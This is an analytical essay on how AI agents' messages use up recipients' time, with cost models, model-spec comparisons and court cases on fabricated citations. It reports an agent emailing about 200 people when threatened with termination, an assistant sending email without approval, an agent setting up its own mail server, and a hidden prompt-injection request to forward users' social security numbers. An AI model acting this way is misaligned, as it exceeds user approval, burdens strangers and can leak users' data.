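The workslop researchers recommend training and trust. In their survey, people who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create workslop, and trust in one's team was associated with 61% less of it. These are correlations, and a manageable workload may make it easier both to trust a team and to write carefully. One of the article's three authors is BetterUp's chief executive, and the company would benefit if employers took the advice.

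Firms have tried AI code review on a large scale, but its effect on reviewers' workload is uncertain. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review did not have less difficulty keeping up. Busier teams may have been more likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit.

Demirer suggests that firms could also use the time AI saves to put more staff on the tasks causing the delay: merging, releasing and maintaining software. This would increase *H* in the formula, but the study didn't test it.

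To know how many people to move, a firm has to measure the time its readers spend. It could do this more easily than an open-source project or a conference because sender and reader have the same employer. JetBrains used a survey question about colleagues' AI-generated material. A firm could ask its teams every few months how many hours they spend reading such material, then subtract those hours from the hours that AI users say they save. *AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, proposes registers of unfinished checking and rights for recipients, but doesn't test them.

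He and colleagues recommend targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review. These recommendations follow from what happened at the company, but nobody there tested them. A target for written comments could backfire, because a reviewer can meet it by adding a pointless comment to code they haven't read.

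## How an agent and those behind it should count other people's time

A firm pays both the people who send reports and the people who read them, so it can add up both costs. When an agent writes to strangers, nobody pays both sides, but the agent or somebody behind it can still estimate how much of the strangers' time a message will take before sending it.

### A rule for sending

A simple rule is to send a message only if its expected benefit to everyone it affects exceeds their expected loss, including the recipients' time. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a project $100 counts as $10. This is the joint break-even calculation, but the sender does it in advance.

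Suppose an agent has scanned an open-source project and has 40 findings. Four describe real problems and are worth $100 each to the project. The other 36 are worthless, but the agent doesn't know which. A maintainer needs half an hour, worth $30, to review each finding. The agent can check each finding itself for $3, and checking all 40 would remove 30 of the 36 worthless ones.

| What the agent does | Findings sent | Value to the project | Cost of review | Cost of checks | Together |
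|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everything | 40 | $400 | $1,200 | $0 | −$800 |
| Checks first | 10 | $400 | $300 | $120 | −$20 |
| Checks first, then adds a summary and a test | 10 | $400 | $150 | $120 | +$130 |

In the last row, a short summary and a test that reproduces the problem halve the time each review takes, and both take an agent very little work to write. The checks are still needed, because reviewing all 40 findings at $15 each would cost $600 and produce a loss of $200.

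The agent has to apply the rule before it starts work and again before it sends anything. In the second row, it would have done better not to check the findings. Once it has spent the $120, though, it should send the remaining ten, which are worth $400 to the project and take $300 of reviewing.

It should also apply the rule to each finding instead of the whole batch. Suppose the checks show that five of the ten findings each have a 70% chance of being real and the other five only 10%. With summaries and tests, each finding costs $15 to review. The first five are well worth sending, but the others are worth only $10 each on average, so dropping them raises the total gain from $130 to $155.

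In the last row of the table, the project gains $250 and the agent's user pays $120, so other people may have to give users a reason to follow the rule.

### Estimating the chance and the cost

The rule depends on the agent's estimates, and AI Village's agents often overestimated what their emails were worth to recipients. An agent can correct for this by keeping a record of its estimates and the results. If it rated 100 findings as 40% likely to be useful and maintainers accepted ten, it should treat the next such finding as 10% likely to be useful. At $15 per review, that finding isn't worth sending. Many recipients never answer, so the agent also has to decide how to count unanswered messages. If it ignores them, it will learn only from the people who were most interested.

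Recipients know best how much of their time a message takes, and some have published policies on what they will accept. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of the AI policies in popular repositories allowed AI-assisted contributions, often with conditions. In another study they cite, projects that adopted an explicit policy had more disclosure of AI use and fuller discussion during review. An agent can read such a policy in seconds. It can also supply most of the explanation and evidence that reviewers want, but only the user can promise to maintain the code.

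The calculation matters most for messages that nobody requested or that go to many people. An agent that is only answering a colleague's question shouldn't spend $3 deciding whether the answer is worth reading.

### A thousand agents with the same finding

Recipients can lose even if every agent follows the rule. Suppose ten agents find the same bug, and a report of it is worth $100 to the project and takes $15 of maintainers' time to review. Each agent considers only its own report and expects a gain of $85. But the project gets the $100 only once and spends $150 on ten reviews, so it loses $50. Maintainers may recognise duplicates faster. If each of the nine extra reports took only five minutes, or $5, the project would gain $40, less than half the $85 it would have gained from one report.

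Duplicates were a problem before agents existed. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which duplicated or outdated work was a common reason for rejecting pull requests. Agents probably make duplicates more common, as they have at curl.

The easiest remedy is to check whether somebody else has already reported the problem. The curl project makes this possible for minor flaws by taking those reports in public. Checking doesn't work for serious flaws, which people report privately, or when several agents all look before any of them has posted.

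Copies of one model could also leave it to chance. Suppose 1,000 copies have the same finding and can't see each other. If each copy sends its report with probability *q*, the chance that none of the other 999 does so is (1 − *q*)⁹⁹⁹. One more report is worth $100 to the project if nobody else sends one, and nothing otherwise. The best *q* is the one at which this expected value equals the $15 cost of a review:

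$100 × (1 − *q*)⁹⁹⁹ = $15

This gives a *q* of about one in 530.

| What the copies do | Reports on average | Chance that the project hears of the bug | Gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them send | 1,000 | 100% | −$14,900 |
| Each sends with a chance of one in 530 | 1.9 | 85% | +$57 |
| One sends for all of them | 1 | 100% | +$85 |

A 15% chance that nobody reports the bug may be acceptable for a $100 problem. For a $100,000 problem, the same calculation gives about nine reports on average and a one in 6,700 chance of none. But the copies can calculate *q* only if they know roughly how many of them there are. The company that runs them can find that out, and it can do even better by keeping a shared list of findings and sending each one once.

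Agents can also overload one person with messages that are all different. Schneier posted two emails from self-described AI agents, and one reader asked in the comments what will happen "when a thousand agents reach the same conclusion about the same researchers". Schneier suspects that models' training data presents him as someone to write to about computer security. If so, copies of a model will tend to keep choosing him, as AI Village's agents chose famous programmers.

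Suppose 1,000 agents each have a useful question for a security expert, and each expert can answer ten. If the agents all write to the best-known expert, 990 get no answer and that expert has to sort through 1,000 emails. If they spread out evenly over 100 experts, every agent gets an answer. An agent should therefore consider who else could help and choose someone less obvious, even if that person knows slightly less. Choosing at random from a list of qualified people would spread the questions out without the agents having to communicate.

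### What developers' documents say about outsiders

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists sending emails among the side effects that models should minimise, along with spending money and deleting files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also wants models to prefer methods that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users alike, which in principle covers the people who receive the emails. But the only lost time on the list of side effects is the time users lose while the model generates text.

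OpenAI looks more closely at how often a model interrupts its user. It says the model and user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" before a long task, covering what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. This agreement should prevent unnecessary questions, since people who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything. OpenAI suggests recording the agreement with fields such as permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost.

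A company could also limit how much of other people's time its agent takes up. With a limit of 250 minutes, the agent could send 500 emails that each take 30 seconds to read, or eight bug reports that each take half an hour to review. These time estimates would be rough, but the agent and its user would at least have to choose whom to bother.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the October 2026 version of the Model Spec is organised, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An agent that ignored a project's limit on pull requests would probably violate those norms. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects.

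However, a user can now switch that guidance off more easily. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from "root" level, which no instruction can override, to "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but includes an AI model's assessment, from Opus, that it is unimportant in practice because users could already do much the same. The guidance still protects recipients only weakly, since the user who can remove it is usually the one who gains from sending.

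A related rule, which remains at root level, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls this a practical point for agents. The rule matters to strangers because an agent that mistook their inboxes for part of a simulation would have no reason to limit what it sends to them.

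The new version also covers what an email may contain. In KIberblick's example, a user once told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it when drafting a message to her colleagues. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI mentions a user who might later regret an angry email. The model can help that user reflect but must leave the decision to them. In both examples, the model is protecting the user's privacy or reputation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. A harder example would be a user who asks for personal emails to 500 people, where each email is harmless but most are unwanted.

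Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a different approach, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasizing character and virtue instead of rules. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to care about "the people its actions affect" as well as those it talks to. It counts physical, psychological, financial, societal and other harms to third parties, so an hour of unwanted reading could qualify. Anthropic also warns that copies of one model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes can build up. Sending a thousand emails to one researcher would be an example.

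Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is mainly concerned with control. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) describes it as 37 pages about keeping humans in control of superintelligence, and reports that Microsoft intends to use the code in developing models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If those rules include the ones recipients set, an agent that reached a project's cap would have to stop and couldn't continue from a second account.

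*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies have little independent guidance for writing these documents. A short paragraph on recipients' time, with a worked example, would therefore be easy to add. It would guide models' behaviour only as far as training succeeds, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

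### Personal agents with an email account

Personal agents now send email for ordinary consumers. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can send email and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

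At that scale, even polite agents can use up a lot of time. If 10 million agents each sent one unrequested email a week and each email took 30 seconds to deal with, recipients would spend about 83,000 hours a week on them, which is the working week of roughly 2,000 people.

The usual safeguard is to ask the user before sending, but agents don't always do so. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that one tester of the personal assistant Instinct, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, said it had sent an "innocuous email" on her behalf without her approval. A harmless email takes as much of the recipient's time as an embarrassing one of the same length, but a company would normally judge such a mistake by the harm to its user, which is small in this case.

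As with Sloan's 500 strangers, approval protects recipients only if the user considers each message. At 20 seconds each, approving 500 emails takes almost three hours. Asking the user to approve everything doesn't work well either, because, as OpenAI describes, users get into the habit of confirming automatically.

A better arrangement would let the agent reply freely to people the user knows, but require it to ask the user before writing to a stranger and limit how many new strangers it can write to per day. A limit of five would hardly affect somebody looking for a plumber. A user who wanted to write to 500 strangers would need 100 days, or could ask the company for a higher limit and explain why.

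### Who should do what

Besides the user, three parties influence what an agent sends. The developer trains the model. The deployer turns it into a working agent by giving it tools, accounts and standing instructions. The platform, such as an email provider or GitHub, carries the messages. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By that principle, each party should handle the part it can see or control better than the others.

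| Party | What it can see or control | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| User | The goal, and how much it matters | Limit the number of strangers, and answer for the messages |
| Deployer | The agent's tools, accounts and records | Require approval, remove duplicates, stop after complaints |
| Developer | The behaviour of every copy | Train and test models to count recipients' time |
| Platform | Totals from all senders | Enforce caps and let recipients set their own terms |

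An agent's instructions can matter more than its model. A commenter on Schneier's post describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, in which an agent called Cass ran a business selling novelty mugs. When Cass faced termination unless it made a sale, it emailed about 200 people and organisations, including a journalist. An agent with that goal has every reason to disregard recipients' time, so whoever set the goal bears most of the responsibility.

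Operators can also give an agent careful rules without considering the people it contacts. One of the agents that wrote to Schneier said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had told it not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. None of these rules limited how many people it could contact. By its own account, it set up a mail server and sent seven messages, of which recipients' providers accepted six and a stricter one refused the seventh because the server's address had no proper name attached.

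That case shows why deployers' limits aren't enough. Someone who controls a computer can give an agent its own mail server, and then only the receiving platform can stop the messages. Platforms can also count messages across many senders, which no single user or deployer can do. But they have little information about how useful a message is, so strict limits will also block useful mail from people with unusual set-ups.

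Developers have the widest influence, because a change in training affects every user who doesn't override it. They could test for this problem by, for example, giving a model 40 findings of mixed quality and a maintainer's published terms, then counting the useful and useless reports it sends. They could also run the test with 1,000 copies of the model to see whether the copies all choose the same recipient.

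When several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others, so the recipient should need to find only one of them. The deployer is usually the best choice, since it can identify the user, stop the agent and complain to the developer. People who run an agent themselves are both user and deployer, and the platform may be the only party that can identify them.

### Paying afterwards: invented citations in court

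Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite decisions an AI model invented. The opposing lawyers and the judge then have to search for cases that don't exist, which takes much longer than generating the citations. Courts already make some of the lawyers who file these documents pay afterward.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known example, a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay the court $5,000. The airline's lawyers, who had been unable to find the cited cases, received nothing for their time, though they had not asked for their fees.

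In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the other side did recover some of its costs. The special master, a private lawyer the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, found a brief persuasive until he looked up the authorities it cited and found that some did not exist. He ordered two law firms to pay the insurance company about $31,100 towards his fees and its legal costs.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), by contrast, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, for a brief full of invented quotations. It refused to award the opponents anything, partly because they had not noticed or reported the inventions. This rewards recipients for checking but gives nothing to a busy recipient who takes a document on trust.

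A fine paid to the court can deter careless lawyers, but it compensates nobody. To deter them fully, the fine must also account for the cases courts miss. If an invented citation costs other people $3,000 and courts catch one in five, the fine would have to be $15,000 for senders to pay the full cost on average. If opponents received the whole fine, they would get five times what they lost, which might tempt some to search for trivial errors. A court could avoid this by giving opponents their actual costs and keeping the rest.

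Courts can do this because they know who signed the document and have power over that person, who could also lose a licence to practise. Curl's maintainers have no such power over an anonymous account. Somebody also has to spend time deciding each case. A judge might reasonably spend hours on a false citation, but nobody would do that for an email that took 30 seconds to read. When each message takes up only a little time, it is less work to require a deposit or set a limit in advance.

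### "Recipients can have AI read for them"

One argument is that AI models can both write and read messages, so nobody would need to worry about how much agents send if everyone let a model watch their inbox. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a writer let ChatGPT watch an inbox and stopped checking it.

AI can save recipients a great deal of screening. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, ten of them are useful, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reading them all takes more than eight hours. If an AI filter passes nine of the useful messages and 5% of the others, about 59 are left to read, which takes half an hour. At a cent per message, the filter costs $10.

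But senders can then send more. If useless messages increase tenfold, about 500 get past the same filter, and reading what is left takes over four hours. The recipient also pays $100 for filtering and still loses one useful message in ten. Better filters would help, though senders can use the same models to find out what gets through.

Filters also do less to reduce the other demands on people's attention. A maintainer who accepts a change is responsible for it, and a person who receives a serious accusation will want to read it. Letting an agent read email from strangers is also risky, because the email may contain instructions aimed at the agent. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a set of productivity tips with a hidden request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them.

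If a one-cent check can recognise a useless message, the sender could run it before sending, for the same cent, and save the recipient from setting up a filter. Recipients will still need filters because they can't rely on every sender to do this, but that doesn't excuse a sender who skips the check.

### Loyalty to the user

People use agents to pursue their own interests and may not want one that weighs every request against the convenience of strangers. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models follow a chain of command instead. If they chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

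This is a good argument against an agent that secretly drops messages it considers wasteful, but a weaker one against an agent that tells its user how much of other people's time the messages would take. Before writing to 500 people, an agent could point out that they would spend about four hours in total reading the emails, suggest the 20 who are most likely to care, and let the user decide. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request while respecting the final decision. Loyal employees also protect their employer's reputation, and a user gains little from sending 500 emails if doing so puts their domain on blocklists.

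Under this rule, the agent also counts the user's benefit in full. If a tenant's heating has failed, their agent should write to the landlord as often as necessary, because the tenant has much more at stake than the landlord's staff. The landlord also owes the tenant an answer, so the tenant shouldn't have to justify the time the staff spend on it. The same applies to an appeal against a government decision.

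The decision is harder when the user gains a little and strangers lose slightly more. If a message earns the user $20 but takes $30 worth of a stranger's time, the rule forbids it, but an agent that counted its user's gains double would send it. Some preference for the user seems reasonable, as it does with a human assistant. But loyalty can't justify counting the stranger's loss as zero, because then no number of recipients would ever be too many.

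### Warnings that nobody requested

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court cases involving AI fabrications, commented on Schneier's post that some agents "definitely do" need to contact third parties in certain circumstances, giving whistleblowing and legal advice as examples. An agent that gives too much weight to a stranger's time might fail to report a leaking pipeline.

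The sending rule still allows such warnings. If an agent estimates that a warning has a 1% chance of preventing $10,000 of damage, the warning is worth $100 on average, which justifies taking half an hour of someone's time. An agent's caution about sending unrequested messages should therefore depend on what is at stake.

When serious crimes are rare, most reports of them can be false alarms even if agents seldom make mistakes. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which involve a serious crime. If the agents report all ten but also raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 other tasks, the authorities receive about 1,010 reports, of which only 1% are true. At an hour per report, the authorities spend about 101 hours for each crime they find. That may be well worth it for a planned murder, but not for a padded expense claim, and the falsely accused lose time as well.

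OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out whistleblowing on the model's own initiative, and Anthropic's constitution largely does so for now. Both restrictions prevent mistaken reports, but they also prevent some correct ones. An agent can usually first tell its own user, who knows more about the situation and can pass the warning on, but this fails when the user is the wrongdoer.

Charlotin argues that people have institutions for such cases and that agents will need similar ones. He has set up a contact point where agents can look for legal help. Someone who has agreed to receive such messages can prepare for them, ask for a fixed format and file duplicates together. Curl's experience shows that agreeing in advance doesn't prevent overload, so the contact point would also need the power to limit or suspend reports.

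### Whether prices favour the rich

Any charge for attention is harder for a poor person to pay than for a rich one. Commenters on Schneier's post suggested that websites admit agents for a tiny payment, and one proposed a hundredth of a cent or whatever covers the site's costs. Almost anyone could afford that, but it would pay only for computing, not for people's time. Thirty seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour is worth 50 cents, 5,000 times as much. At 50 cents a message, a company could easily write to 1,000 people, while someone looking for a first job might hesitate to write to ten.

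Valuing time in dollars has a similar problem on the receiving side. If an agent uses recipients' wages, a minute of a lawyer's time may count as much as half an hour of a badly paid clerk's. An agent that followed the rule strictly would send its messages of doubtful value to the clerk. Counting everybody's minutes equally would prevent this but lose some economic efficiency. It would also be simpler, since an agent rarely knows what a stranger earns.

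Platforms also don't have to charge senders money. A cap on messages gives everyone the same number of chances, as long as nobody can buy more accounts. Or a platform could let each person write to a few strangers a day for free and require a refundable deposit only for messages beyond that. The job applicant would pay nothing, and the company would have to risk $500 to reach 1,000 people at 50 cents each.

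Free messaging doesn't give everyone an equal chance of being read, though. When sending costs almost nothing, most of a recipient's attention goes to whoever sends the most, which favors people who can afford to run thousands of agents. Recipients who can't keep up may then read only messages from people they already know. An applicant who sends one carefully written letter loses more from that than from a deposit that is refunded when the recipient reads the letter and doesn't mind having received it.
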